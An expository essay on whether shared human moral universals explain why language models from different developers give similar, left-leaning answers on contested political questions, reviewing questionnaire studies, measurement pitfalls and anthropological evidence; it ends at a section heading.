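# Human moral universals and the agreement of language models on contested questions

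## Thin values, contested questions and how a model's opinion is measured

Large language models are programs that learn from very large collections of text and write replies to users. People ask assistants that run on them, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, about morals and politics. Nearly everybody, in nearly every society, agrees that it is wrong to hurt someone for no reason, but economists, parties and voters have long disagreed about whether the state should set a minimum wage. Language models tend to agree with one another on both universal and contested questions, even when rival companies in different countries built them. On contested questions like the minimum wage, their answers usually fall on the economically left and socially liberal side.

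Language models unsurprisingly agree about harm, since they learned from human writing and nearly all writers agree about it. Their agreement about wages is harder to explain, because human writing contains both answers to that question, with arguments for each. Models that mirrored this writing should hedge or differ from one another. Instead, each model gives one answer, and the answers are much the same. It is not obvious that values all humans share could explain this, since those values have not led humans to agree.

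### Thin and thick

Here, a thin universal is a value that people in nearly all societies hold in a form too general to specify whom it covers, what counts as an instance or which value takes priority in a conflict. Examples are returning favours, caring for kin and dividing things fairly. A thick stance is a specific answer to a specific question, such as support for a higher minimum wage, and involves a ranking of values and some beliefs about facts. A question is contested when large, informed groups, within a society or between societies, give opposite answers to it.

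A real questionnaire item shows the distance between thin and thick values. Before the 2023 Swiss parliamentary election, the Smartvote questionnaire for candidates included the question of whether Switzerland should introduce a national minimum wage of CHF 4,000 a month. Before answering yes, someone who wants workers treated fairly still has to decide whether fair pay means pay that covers a person's needs or pay that worker and employer freely agree on, how many jobs a wage floor at that level would eliminate, and how much any job losses should count against the gains to other workers. Two people who care equally about fairness can disagree on any of these points.

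The vocabulary comes from *Thick and Thin* (1994), by the American political philosopher Michael Walzer. The book starts from a television picture from late 1989 of people marching through Prague with signs that read "Truth" and "Justice". Walzer knew little of the marchers' culture, but he understood the signs at once and could have joined the march. He thought the marchers wanted an end to arbitrary arrests, a law that treated everyone alike and the abolition of the party elite's privileges, and that they had no particular theory of distributive justice in mind. He argues that if the same people had designed a health care system, they would have drawn on their own history and culture, and would not have insisted that the rest of the world endorse the result.

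Walzer calls what the onlookers recognised a minimal morality. He thinks that a written version would consist mostly of prohibitions, against murder, deceit, torture, oppression and tyranny. The maximal morality of a particular society also includes its settled views on welfare, taxes, schools and much else. Walzer argues that morality is "thick from the beginning", and that the minimum is only a set of features that recur in many full moralities and become visible on special occasions, such as a confrontation with tyranny. He therefore rejects the picture, common among philosophers, of a thin core that each culture then elaborates. His example from the Bible is the prophet Isaiah, who condemned "grinding the face of the poor". Modern readers see the injustice immediately but still disagree about what treating the poor justly would involve. A minimum wage is one proposal for doing so, and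 if Walzer is right, nobody can derive a position on wages from the minimal morality alone.

Walzer warns that there is no neutral moral language in which to write the minimum down. Anyone who tries will use the idiom of their own full morality, and Americans and Europeans of his time would use the language of rights. He makes a related objection to the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who located the shared minimum in fair rules of discussion. Walzer replies that rules making all speakers free and equal are already rather more than a minimum. His warning applies to any attempt to explain models' political answers by universal values, because the explanation is circular if the list of universals already includes the contested content.

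Walzer argues from examples rather than surveys. He concedes that Prague is culturally close to his readers, and asks them to imagine the same march in Rangoon or Beijing. He uses "thick" to describe the whole morality of a society, whereas a thick stance is a single answer of the kind such a morality supplies.

The philosopher Bernard Williams and Walzer both took the word "thick" from the anthropologist Clifford Geertz, but they used it differently. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts*, Williams used "thick concept" in 1985 for a concept, such as courage or brutality, that both describes and evaluates an act. "Good" and "wrong", by contrast, evaluate an act with little description. "Cruel" is therefore thick in Williams's sense, although a ban on cruelty is about as thin as a rule can be in Walzer's.

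### Agreement, lean and closeness to people

Discussions of political bias in language models often conflate three quantities. Agreement among models is the degree to which different models give the same answers. Lean is the direction of those answers, such as to the left. Closeness is how well the answers match those of some group of people. A toy example shows that each can occur without the other two.

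Suppose three models answer six yes-or-no questions, each with a left-wing answer (L) and a right-wing answer (R). The majority of the public answers L to the first three questions and R to the last three. Agreement is the share of questions that two models answer the same way, averaged over the three pairs.

| Case | Model A | Model B | Model C | Agreement | Left answers | Match with the public |
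|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement only | L R R L L R | L R R L L R | L R R L L R | 100% | 50% | 33% |
| Lean only | R L L R L L | L R L L R L | L L R L L R | 33% | 67% | 50% |
| Closeness only | R L L L R R | L R L R L R | L L R R R L | 33% | 50% | 67% |

The lowest agreement three models can have on yes-or-no questions is 33%, because at least two of them always give the same answer. In the "lean only" case, agreement is at this minimum even though every model gives the left answer four times out of six.

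A shared lean produces a good deal of agreement by itself. If every model gave the left answer to every question, the models would agree completely. Suppose instead that each model gives the left answer to a share *p* of the questions, and chance decides, separately for each model, which questions those are. Two models will then give the same answer to a share *p*² + (1 − *p*)² of the questions on average, which is 50% for *p* = 0.5, 68% for *p* = 0.8 and 82% for *p* = 0.9. Only agreement above that level shows that the models tend to match on individual questions, and an explanation of the lean does not necessarily explain this additional agreement.

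Real measurements diverge in a similar way. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, analysed the Smartvote answers of 66 models and found them in one narrow cluster, left of the centre of the Swiss parliament. He also asked the leading models to vote on 48 national referenda that Switzerland had held since 2021. Agreement with the actual outcomes ranged from 60.4% for xAI's Grok 4.20 to 97.9% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Models with similar questionnaire answers thus differed widely in how often they agreed with the electorate, though the two results come from different instruments. The high scores may also partly reflect memorisation, because the training text probably included news of most of these votes. Barmettler compared votes from before and after each model's release and found no significant drop in agreement, but few of the votes took place after release.

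The claim that models are "close to human opinion" is also incomplete unless it names the group they are compared with. A model's answers can match those of Swiss voters but not Swiss members of parliament, or those of educated Americans but almost no one else.

### How a model comes to give an answer

"Opinion" here means the answer a model gives to a question. The word doesn't imply that the model has beliefs or convictions.

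A developer makes such a model in two broad stages. In the first, the developer trains a network to predict text. Given a passage, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), and training adjusts the network to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. The resulting base model has no single answer to the wage question. It may continue the sentence with a newspaper column in favour, a business lobby's leaflet against, or more questions from an economics exam, because all of these follow similar sentences in its training text.

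Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. The developer trains it on example answers, so that it replies to questions instead of continuing them. People or other models then judge which of two replies is better, and further training makes the preferred kind of reply more likely. After this stage, the model answers the wage question in a fairly constant voice. The mix of text in pretraining and the examples and judgments in post-training could each, in principle, give its answer a political direction.

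To tell the stages apart, researchers also need an answer from the base model, but base models often fail to produce a well-formed one. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem with Meta's Llama 3 models by reading the probabilities directly. For each questionnaire item, they recorded the permitted answer to which the model assigned the highest probability as the next piece of text.

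This is a sensible rule, but it ignores how far the top answer leads the others. A model that gives "agree" 31% and "disagree" 29% is recorded the same way as one that gives them 90% and 2%, so two models can match on every recorded answer even if one is almost evenly split. Similar information is lost with finished assistants when researchers set the temperature, which controls how much chance enters the output, to zero, because the model then gives its most probable answer nearly every time. Barmettler used temperature zero. Sakhawat and colleagues used 0.7 for the assistants and ran each questionnaire ten times, which captures some of the variation in a model's answers.

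### Three ways of asking

Most of the early evidence comes from agree-or-disagree items. The best-known set is the Political Compass, a website with 62 propositions and four possible responses, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. It replaces the single line from left to right with two axes. To show why one line is not enough, it gives the example of France's National Front, which commentators place on the far right although its economic policies have sometimes been to the left of the Socialists'. The horizontal axis is economic and runs from collective control of the economy on the left to free competition on the right. The vertical axis is social and runs from "authoritarian" at the top to "libertarian" at the bottom. People in the lower-left quadrant are economically left and socially liberal. Here, "left-libertarian" refers to that quadrant, not to the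 philosophical school of the same name.

The label on the Compass's vertical axis, which measures social views, can mislead. Sakhawat and colleagues gave their models two other political questionnaires and compared the scores. The economic axes of all three tests correlated above 0.9. The Compass's social axis barely correlated with a scale of attitudes to authority (0.03), but correlated fairly strongly with a scale of cultural progressivism (the paper gives the size as 0.64 in one place and 0.72 in another). A model's "libertarian" score is therefore better evidence of liberal views on topics like family and sexuality than of distrust of the state. These results need some caution because the models' scores were close together, which tends to weaken correlations.

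Some Compass items are also closer to thin values than to policy. One is about whether economic globalisation should primarily serve humanity or multinational corporations. A respondent can side with humanity based on thin values alone, without having a view on any tariff or tax.

A forced choice between outcomes prevents a language model from agreeing with everything. The researcher describes two states of the world, such as a rise in the minimum wage and a cut in income tax, and asks the model which is better. After many such comparisons, a statistical model assigns each outcome a score *u*, so that the probability of choosing *x* over *y* is 1 / (1 + e^−(*u*ₓ − *u*ᵧ)). If two scores differ by one point, the language model chooses the higher-scoring outcome about 73% of the time. The method produces a ranking, which a thin universal lacks, but it also forces a choice where a person might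 have declined to make one.

Voting advice applications, like Germany's Wahl-O-Mat and Switzerland's Smartvote, are questionnaires on policy proposals that match a respondent to parties or candidates. Their items name a measure and often an amount, such as the CHF 4,000 wage. Politicians have answered them too, so Barmettler could compare the models with 184 elected members of the Swiss National Council. Smartvote has 75 questions, mostly with four possible answers, which he coded as yes (100), rather yes (75), rather no (25) and no (0). To score a model's agreement with a party, he squared the difference between the model's answer and each party member's, averaged the squares over questions and members, divided by 100² and subtracted the result from one.

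Percentages from this formula can overstate agreement. A "yes" and a "rather yes" score 94%, which seems right, but a "rather yes" and a "rather no" score 75%, although the two respondents are on opposite sides. A model and a party could therefore disagree mildly about every question and still score 75%. The scores are useful for showing which party a model is nearest to, but much less useful for counting the positions they share.

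### Three views of the agreement

One view is that language models agree on contested questions because they have learned the values common to nearly all people and apply them to particular cases. A second view is that models agree because developers train them on much the same text and reward much the same kinds of reply, so they would agree on other answers if the text and rewards had been different. A third view is that the agreement depends on how the question is asked, and that it weakens or changes direction when models face concrete decisions instead of abstract statements and fixed answer options.

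## How closely models agree on contested political questions

All three views assume that models agree on contested questions, so it matters how much and in what way they agree. Researchers have measured this agreement by comparing models' positions on a political map, their individual answers and their rankings. The results are mostly consistent, though some of the best-known numbers are easy to misread.

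### One quadrant of the map

Sakhawat and colleagues gave the Political Compass and two similar questionnaires, SapplyValues (46 items) and 8Values (70 items), to 26 models available in late 2025, and averaged each model's scores over ten runs. On the Compass, 25 of the 26 models (96.2%, though the abstract gives 96.3%) fell in the left-libertarian quadrant. The exception was Command R, from the Canadian company Cohere, which scored slightly authoritarian on the social axis. Adding seven models from a separate test of prompt wording brings the total to 31 of 33 (93.9%).

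Models in the same quadrant can still have very different scores. Each axis of the Compass runs from −10 to 10. IBM's Granite 3.3 8B scored −1.9 on the economic axis and −1.4 on the social axis, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored −6.5 and −7.8. Both count as left-libertarian, but Granite is much closer to the centre of the map than to Gemini. Most of the models are closer together on the economic axis, where 20 of the 26 scored between −2.5 and −5.5.

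SapplyValues scores attitudes to authority separately from cultural progressivism. All 26 models scored as progressive, but 21 also scored slightly in favor of authority. This fits the earlier finding that a "libertarian" score on the Compass mostly reflects liberal views on culture.

A position on the map is also an average over dozens of items, so two models can have the same position while disagreeing on many of them. The number of models in a quadrant is good evidence of a shared political leaning, but only weak evidence that they agree on particular questions.

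The study contains another figure that readers could mistake for a measure of agreement. The researchers gave the questionnaires to seven models with ten different opening lines, such as "What is your opinion on the following proposition" and "How do you feel about the following proposition". They then calculated how much of the variation in scores came from the model and how much from the opening line. For the model, the measure is

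η² = (variation between the models' average scores) / (total variation in the scores).

On the five axes in the paper's main results, differences between models accounted for 90% to 98% of the variation, and differences in the opening line accounted for less than 2%.

A high η² shows that each model has a stable position of its own, but not how far apart those positions are. Suppose three models nearly agree, with average economic scores of −4.0, −4.1 and −4.2, and each varies by about 0.01 from run to run. Their η² is about 0.99. Three models spread from left to right, at −8, 0 and 8, also have an η² of about 0.99 if each varies by about 0.5. If the models were identical, so that only chance separated their scores, η² would be close to zero.

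The result is evidence against the idea that the models' positions are noise and would differ on another day. It is much weaker evidence that wording doesn't matter, because the researchers changed only the opening line. They kept the answer options and the required format the same, and they left the propositions unchanged, reasoning that rewording a standard questionnaire can change what it measures.

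### Closer together than party colleagues

Barmettler's Smartvote results come closer to measuring agreement, because he compared answers question by question. He gave the questionnaire to 72 models between January 2025 and March 2026 and kept 66, from 27 model families. Each question came in German, with background information and arguments for and against. He left out eight questions about dividing up a budget, which didn't fit the analysis, and used the other 67. He also dropped four models that refused to answer more than a quarter of the questions, so the results describe models that are willing to answer. One of the four, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, refused 84% of the questions.

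Barmettler drew his map with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of answers varies most. He applied it only to the answers of the 184 members of parliament and then placed the models on the resulting map. Its two axes capture 67% of the variation among the members, and the main axis puts the parties in nearly the usual order from left to right. The average model is 131.2 units from the average member, about the same distance as moving all 67 answers by 16 points on the 100-point answer scale (16 × √67 ≈ 131). Moving every answer from "yes" to "rather yes" would be a somewhat larger change.

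The models are to the left of the average member, but not on the far left. Their average position is closest to the Green Liberals and the Centre, two parties near the middle of the Swiss spectrum. Individual models range from the Social Democrats to the Centre. In four of the six parties, members vary more along the left-right axis than the 66 models do.

Barmettler also used the squared-difference formula to score every pair among the flagship models of 19 families. The average was 92.3%, against 88.6% for pairs of politicians from the same party. Because the formula squares differences, this score can differ from the share of questions on which two models give the same answer. Two models score 92.3% if one answers "yes" and the other "no" on 7.7% of the questions and they match exactly on the rest. They get the same score if one answers "rather yes" and the other "rather no" on 31% of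 the questions and they match on the rest, which puts them on opposite sides of almost a third of the questionnaire.

There is a limit in the other direction too. If two models took the same side on every question and differed only between "yes" and "rather yes", or "no" and "rather no", their score could not fall below 93.75%. An average of 92.3% means that at least some pairs take opposite sides on some questions. (Barmettler filled in missing answers with the neutral midpoint, which blurs these limits a little.)

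The comparison with parties also needs care. Two politicians who answer with a firm "yes" and a firm "no" lose four times as many points as two models that answer "rather yes" and "rather no". If the models hedge more than the politicians do, part of the 3.7-point gap reflects milder answers rather than closer views. Barmettler treats the comparison as descriptive because each model appears in many pairs, so the pairs are not independent. The result is still remarkable. One would expect politicians, who join a party because they share its positions, to agree more than models built by competing companies.

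A shared political lean may not be enough to produce this much agreement. Under the interpretation of the 92.3% figure that allows the most disagreement, two models take the same side on 69% of the questions. If each model's left answers were spread randomly across the questions, each would have to answer about 81% of them to the left for the two to agree that often. This seems high for models whose average position is closest to two parties near the middle, so the models probably also tend to give left answers to the same questions.

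The breakdown by policy area fits this reading. The models were significantly to the left of parliament in 9 of 13 areas, but showed no significant lean on democracy and media, security, foreign policy or ethics. A general left-wing disposition should have appeared in all 13. The result for ethics is particularly interesting because shared moral values ought to matter most there. However, 67 questions over 13 areas leaves about five for each, so a modest lean could easily go undetected. Neither a model's release date nor the public availability of its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) predicted its position. The lean did not appear in Swiss referenda, where most of the flagship models moved towards the centre parties.

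### Rankings of outcomes

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) made models choose between pairs of outcomes instead of answering a questionnaire. They presented each pair in both orders, in case the order influenced the answer, and sampled repeatedly to measure the share of replies that favoured each outcome.

To turn these shares into a ranking, they used a Thurstonian model, named after the American psychologist Louis Thurstone. It treats the value, or utility, of an outcome *o* as a quantity that fluctuates from one question to the next around an average μ(*o*), with variance σ²(*o*). The probability that a language model chooses *x* over *y* is then

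P(*x* ≻ *y*) = Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If the averages differ by one point and both variances are 0.5, the model chooses the better outcome 84% of the time. If both variances are 2, it does so only 69% of the time. The simpler formula for forced choices has a single score for each outcome. The second number, σ², allows the fit to distinguish an outcome that the model values only moderately from one on which its answers are unstable. The researchers choose the averages and variances that best reproduce the observed choices.

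In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues estimated the utilities that 23 models assigned to 500 outcomes, which ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They compared the models' lists of utilities by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists are proportional and 0 when they are unrelated. They also sorted the models by their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. Models with higher scores had more similar utilities, and the spread among models of similar ability fell substantially as ability rose. The researchers call this utility convergence.

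Agreement between models on the 500 outcomes may not mean that they agree about politics, because many of the outcomes are not contested. For example, the outcomes include receiving $5,000 and receiving a ceramic coffee mug, and two models can both prefer the money without sharing any political views.

The other reason is statistical. Less capable models answer less consistently. In the same study, they more often produced cycles, in which a model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*, while the largest models did so less than 1% of the time. Inconsistent answers add noise to the estimated utilities, which lowers the measured correlation between any two models. If the true correlation is always 0.8, the measured correlation is 0.4 when half the variation in each model's estimated utilities is noise, and 0.76 when only 5% is. Some of the convergence could therefore come from capable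 models answering more consistently, without their preferences having become more similar.

A separate experiment dealt with contested questions directly, using 150 proposals for US policy in areas such as health care, education and immigration. One proposal was to abolish the federal death penalty and encourage the states to follow. For comparison, the researchers had Meta's Llama 3.3 70B imitate more than 30 political figures and party averages, and placed these on the same map as the language models. The main axis separated left from right, and the language models formed a tight cluster, which the researchers consider consistent with earlier reports of a left-leaning bias.

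This cluster's position relative to real politicians is uncertain because the politicians' positions on the map come from one language model's impression of them. The models' closeness to each other is less uncertain, since it depends mainly on their own choices. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that the models converge because developers train large models on overlapping text, but they did not test this hypothesis.

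### Model size and the strength of the lean

If capable models resemble each other more, they might also lean more strongly in their shared direction. Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in *Large Means Left*, using the 38 statements of the Wahl-O-Mat for Germany's 2025 federal election. They gave seven open-weight models the statements in German and in English. For each model, they calculated how well its answers matched the positions of five Bundestag parties, then divided the seats of an imaginary parliament according to these matches. The model's score is the average position of the seats, where 0% is the centre and 100% means the leftmost party holds all of them.

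Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) scored 9% to the left on average. Those with 32 billion scored 14%, and the largest scored 22%. The scores look small partly because every party receives some seats. The scale also follows the seating order of the Bundestag, which puts the Greens exactly in the middle, so agreement with them counts as centrist.

Seven models is a small sample, and the two largest are both versions of Meta's Llama. Sakhawat and colleagues published Political Compass scores that allow a rough check with other developers' models. Their data include five pairs, each with a lighter and a heavier model of the same generation from the same company. Lower scores are further left on the economic axis and more liberal on the social axis.

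| Lighter model | Economic | Social | Heavier model | Economic | Social |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | −3.4 | −5.5 | GPT-5 | −5.4 | −6.1 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | −4.2 | −4.6 | GPT-4.1 | −5.0 | −5.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −5.3 | −5.6 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | −6.5 | −7.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | −3.7 | −3.9 | Llama 3 70B | −3.8 | −4.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | −3.2 | −4.4 | Llama 4 Maverick | −4.2 | −4.1 |

The larger model is further left on the economic axis in all five pairs and more liberal on the social axis in four. For Llama 3, the economic difference is smaller than the variation between runs. However, Barmettler cites a 2026 study by Tai-Quan Peng and colleagues, *Beyond Partisan Leaning*, as finding that a model's size does not predict its political position.

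Inconsistency may be part of the explanation here too. A model that answered the Wahl-O-Mat at random would match every party about equally well and score close to 0%. A small model that has learned the same lean as a large one, but answers less reliably, would therefore appear more centrist. Exler and colleagues think the lean most likely comes from bias in the training data. Their results are consistent with larger models either having a stronger lean or expressing the same lean more clearly.

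### Clear-cut and disputed moral cases

Agreement among models is surprising only where people disagree. If 98% of people give the same answer to a question, two people picked at random will match 96% of the time, and two models that learned from human writing should match about as often. If people are split 60 to 40, two people will match only 52% of the time. If two models match 90% of the time on such a question, their agreement needs a special explanation.

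*Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023) tested 28 models on 687 clear-cut moral scenarios, in which human annotators preferred one of two actions, and 680 disputed ones, in which both actions had a serious drawback. In one clear-cut scenario, a driver can slow down for a pedestrian or accelerate and hit them. In one disputed scenario, a terminally ill mother in constant pain asks her child to help her die. The study presented each scenario in six forms, combining three phrasings of the question with two orders of the options, and sampled several replies to each form.

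In the clear-cut cases, most models chose the common-sense action, and the main exceptions were very small models. In the disputed cases, most models were uncertain, as the researchers had expected, but seven had clear preferences, favouring one action over the other by about 80 to 20 on average. Four of the seven also tended to favour the same actions: OpenAI's GPT-4, two versions of Anthropic's Claude and Google's PaLM 2. Across the disputed scenarios, the preferences of any two of these four correlated at 0.75 or higher. None of the four correlated above 0.28 with any model in a second, mostly open-source group. Scherrer and colleagues suspected that training on human preferences had produced the four models' agreement.

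All four models preferred to refuse the mother's request, to continue a revolution against an oppressive regime despite the deaths it would cause, and to tell a colleague that someone else had taken credit for their work. Refusing the mother is not an obviously liberal answer, so models can agree on a disputed case even when their answer doesn't show the liberal lean they have on political questionnaires. But these models are now more than three years old, and the researchers found the group by searching for clusters, which tends to pick out the models that happen to be most alike.

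Research confirms that newer models match human moral judgments well where people agree. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) compares models' moral verdicts with those of the majority of human annotators using Cohen's kappa, a measure on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The leading models reached about 0.85 and agreed even more closely with each other. The models and the annotators still differed in the moral grounds they gave for their verdicts.

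The later study closest to the comparison of clear-cut and disputed cases is a small one by an independent researcher. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) asked five models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba for a yes-or-no verdict on 100 scenarios. All five gave the same verdict on 79. On the other 21, agreement was near chance, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.08, compared with 0.78 for the whole set. Like kappa, alpha is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, but it works for any number of raters.

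Madur acknowledges that this contrast arises partly because he sorted the scenarios by whether the models agreed. When five models are not unanimous on a yes-or-no question, they must split 4–1, in which case six of the ten possible pairs match, or 3–2, in which case four do. The 21 "disputed" scenarios averaged 5.4 matching pairs, so only one model differed from the rest in about fifteen of them, and about six split 3–2.

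The 21 scenarios are mainly cases that divide moral philosophers and often the public, such as pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley, torturing a suspect to find a bomb, harmless acts that break a taboo, and editing the genes of embryos. The models therefore tended to disagree where people do. When Madur turned on the models' reasoning mode, in which they work through a problem before answering, the average number of matching pairs rose from 5.4 to 6.7. This increase would not be statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons in the study, and with reasoning on, one model dissented in each of four cases that had been unanimous.

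Models disagree even more about everyday quarrels. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) compared the verdicts of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and DeepSeek V3 on 2,939 accounts of personal conflicts from an online forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Each pair of models gave the same verdict 63% to 77% of the time, with kappas from 0.32 to 0.62. The people in such quarrels usually all value honesty, loyalty and fair treatment but disagree about what these required of them, so these thin values leave the answer open. These figures are not on the same scale as Barmettler's, but on Swiss policy proposals the models were closer together than members of the same party. Since models from different developers give different answers in many other disputes, their agreement on contested political questions is what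 most needs explaining.

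## The view that human universals explain the agreement

Shared human values could explain the agreement among models without anyone having biased them. People everywhere depend on cooperation and approve of those who cooperate, and their writing reflects this. A company in California and a company in China could train their models on quite different text and still give them the same basic values. If the models then applied those values carefully to wages or migration, they might reach the same answers. This explanation requires that such values exist and lead to the answers the models give. There is good evidence that they exist, but they are much more general than anything on a political questionnaire.

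### Seven values in 60 societies

The most systematic evidence comes from a test of morality-as-cooperation, the theory that moral rules solve recurrent problems of cooperation. *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse, 2019) takes these problems from evolutionary biology and from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. For example, a gene for helping siblings can spread if the sibling gains more than twice what the helper loses, because a sibling has an even chance of carrying the same gene. The theory therefore predicts that people will approve of helping family. The paper derives seven values in this way.

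| Value | Problem of cooperation | Examples from the researchers' codebook |
|---|---|---|
| Family values | How to allocate resources among relatives | Caring for a frail relative, siding with family in a dispute |
| Group loyalty | How to coordinate when everyone gains from acting together | Adopting local conventions, going to war for the group |
| Reciprocity | How to stop free riders from taking benefits without paying the cost | Returning a favour, seeking revenge for an injury |
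| Bravery | How to settle a conflict by showing strength instead of fighting to the end | Withstanding pain, taking risks to help others |
| Respect | How to settle the same conflict by giving way | Obeying superiors, deferring to elders |
| Fairness | How to settle a conflict over something divisible | Splitting the spoils, meeting in the middle |
| Property | How to settle a conflict over something one side already holds | Not stealing, not trespassing |

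Curry and colleagues predicted that people in every society would regard all seven kinds of behaviour as morally good. They tested this with the Human Relations Area Files, an archive of ethnographies (anthropologists' descriptions of particular societies), using its standard sample of 60 societies from six regions. For each society, the archive holds at least 1,200 pages of cultural data, and at least one trained ethnographer had lived there for more than a year and knew the language. The researchers collected passages that the archive's indexers had filed under ethics or norms and added others by keyword search. This gave them 3,460 paragraphs from 603 sources, dating from 1704 to 2009.

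Two of the authors read every paragraph and recorded whether it presented any of the seven behaviours as good or bad. A third coder, who did not know the hypothesis, then read the 1,426 paragraphs that the authors had found relevant, and the three discussed their differences until they agreed. This left 962 observations, 961 of them positive.

The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia. According to an ethnographer, they admired open theft because it showed that the thief was not intimidated by other people's power. Curry and colleagues interpret this as one cooperative value (displaying strength) overriding another (respecting property). Seven other paragraphs about the Chuuk present respect for property as good.

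The evidence is patchier when counted by society. The coders found approval of respecting property in 54 of the 60 societies, helping family in 47, helping the group in 44, reciprocity in 43, respect for superiors in 35, bravery in 32 and fair division in only 9. They had positive evidence for 264 of the 420 combinations of a society and a value, an average of 4.4 of the seven values per society, and no evidence either way for the other 156. They found more of the values in societies with more paragraphs in the archive (a correlation of 0.43), which suggests many of the gaps reflect what ethnographers happened to write down.

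The near-perfect score of 961 out of 962 is partly due to the coding rules. Coders counted a mere mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" as approval, and an ethnographer who writes about "loyalty" has already chosen an approving word. The result still matters, because the coders found no society that condemned any of the seven behaviours in general, in 300 years of ethnography by writers with no stake in the theory.

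The coders had the most trouble with fairness. Before their discussion, the third coder and the authors gave the same mark to 87% of the 1,426 paragraphs, but in nearly all of these neither found fairness. Both found it in only 22 paragraphs, while just one did in 185. Cohen's kappa was therefore only 0.14, compared with 0.47 to 0.75 for the other six values. The third coder had counted sharing in general, while the authors wanted only cases in which dividing something settled or prevented a dispute. Under the authors' stricter definition, 17 paragraphs remained. People who argue for higher wages or more redistribution usually appeal to fairness, so the evidence is weakest for the universal most relevant to the models' economic answers.

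A later study, *Moral universals* (Alfano, Cheong and Curry, 2024), covered many more societies but measured less. The researchers compiled a dictionary of moral words and phrases, such as "split the difference" for fairness and "first come first served" for property, and used a computer to count them in 9,653 paragraphs about ethics from 256 societies, including the original 60. They found signs of most of the seven values in most societies, with only small differences between regions and between ways of making a living.

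Word counts cannot distinguish praise from blame. A sentence that recommends helping one's family gets the same score as one that condemns it, so the researchers could not retest the finding that approval is universal. The dictionary also produces many false alarms. It flagged family values in 579 paragraphs about the original societies. Human coders had found them in 138, and the dictionary missed 28 of those. It detected fairness in 58% of the original societies, compared with 15% in the hand-coded data. Alfano and colleagues argue that the errors were probably similar in the new societies, which would make the true frequencies similar too. This is plausible, but Curry worked on both studies, so the second is not an independent check on the first.

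Alfano and colleagues also read some of the paragraphs themselves and found more cases like the Chuuk. Bedouin took pride in stealing an enemy's cattle, and Greek shepherds admired an animal thief who escaped capture. The researchers think values compete in such cases, and courage outweighs property. Their example of the !Kung San in southern Africa fits this interpretation less well. According to the ethnographer, the !Kung, whose heroes were healers, attached no value to fighting and had no ideal of brave, aggressive masculinity.

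A better-known list of universals has less evidence to support it. In *Human Universals* (1991), the American anthropologist Donald Brown claimed that every society has moral notions of reciprocity, generosity, empathy, hospitality, sexual modesty and property. Curry and colleagues point out that the book contains no data on these claims, and they treat the list as a set of hypotheses.

Curry has described his results more boldly in public. "Everyone everywhere shares a common moral code," he said, as quoted in Quartz's *The seven moral rules that supposedly unite humanity*. The codebook suggests a looser agreement. Fairness includes dividing the spoils equally or according to effort, reciprocity includes both revenge and forgiveness, and respect for property covers not stealing "from your group at least". The researchers also noticed that societies differed considerably in who could own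 what, and that in some of them people could own each other. A slaveholding society and one that had abolished slavery could therefore both count as valuing property.

### The missing rule against harm

The seven morals do not include a ban on hurting others without reason, which many people would put at the top of any list of universal morals. The psychologist Paul Bloom raised this omission in a commentary printed with the 2019 article. He suspects that people in any community would condemn a visitor who punched a stranger in the face, and he suggests that such acts may be closer to the core of morality than bravery or property. Curry and colleagues reply that people judge harm by its role in cooperation. They expect people to condemn battery, approve of punishment and self-defence, and treat harm in some kinds of competition as morally neutral.

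Separate evidence supports a narrow version of Bloom's claim. Fessler, Barrett and colleagues (2015), in *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies*, read seven short stories to 237 adults in California, a Ukrainian village and five small-scale societies in South America, Fiji, Indonesia and Melanesia. In one story a man beats his wife without provocation, and in others a man steals a stranger's money, rapes a woman he does not know or bribes a witness. Averaged over the stories, 95.2% of participants rated the act as bad or extremely bad. A high figure is not surprising, because the researchers had chosen clear violations, but the similarity of the responses across such different ways of life is more significant.

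However, the participants in all seven societies judged the same act less harshly if it had happened long ago or far away. In four of the seven, they also judged it less harshly if a local authority had said it was not bad.

The philosopher Jesse Prinz, in *Is Morality Innate?*, denies that there is a universal ban on harm. He lists forms of harm that are tolerated around the world, including war, corporal punishment, painful initiations and violent sports. Among the Ilongot of the Philippines, a boy did not count as a man until he had taken the head of an innocent person from another village, and the women cheered when he came home. Prinz accepts that people everywhere object to gratuitous harm, but he thinks this amounts to a rule to harm people only when the pros outweigh the cons. He calls such a rule empty, because it would be just as true with any other verb in place of "harm".

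Prinz is right that the exceptions differ enormously, but the rule may not be quite as empty as he suggests. The thief in the study by Fessler and colleagues gained a stranger's money, so for him the pros may well have outweighed the cons. People in all seven societies still condemned the theft, so they evidently did not accept an offender's own gain as a sufficient reason for it. That is a real restriction on conduct, though it is far too general to settle anything about wages or taxes.

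People also share some patterns of judgment in harder cases. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) analysed 70,000 responses to three dilemmas about sacrificing one life to save several. It found the same qualitative pattern of preferences in all 42 countries, but the strength of the pattern varied substantially between countries.

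### Objections to the seven values

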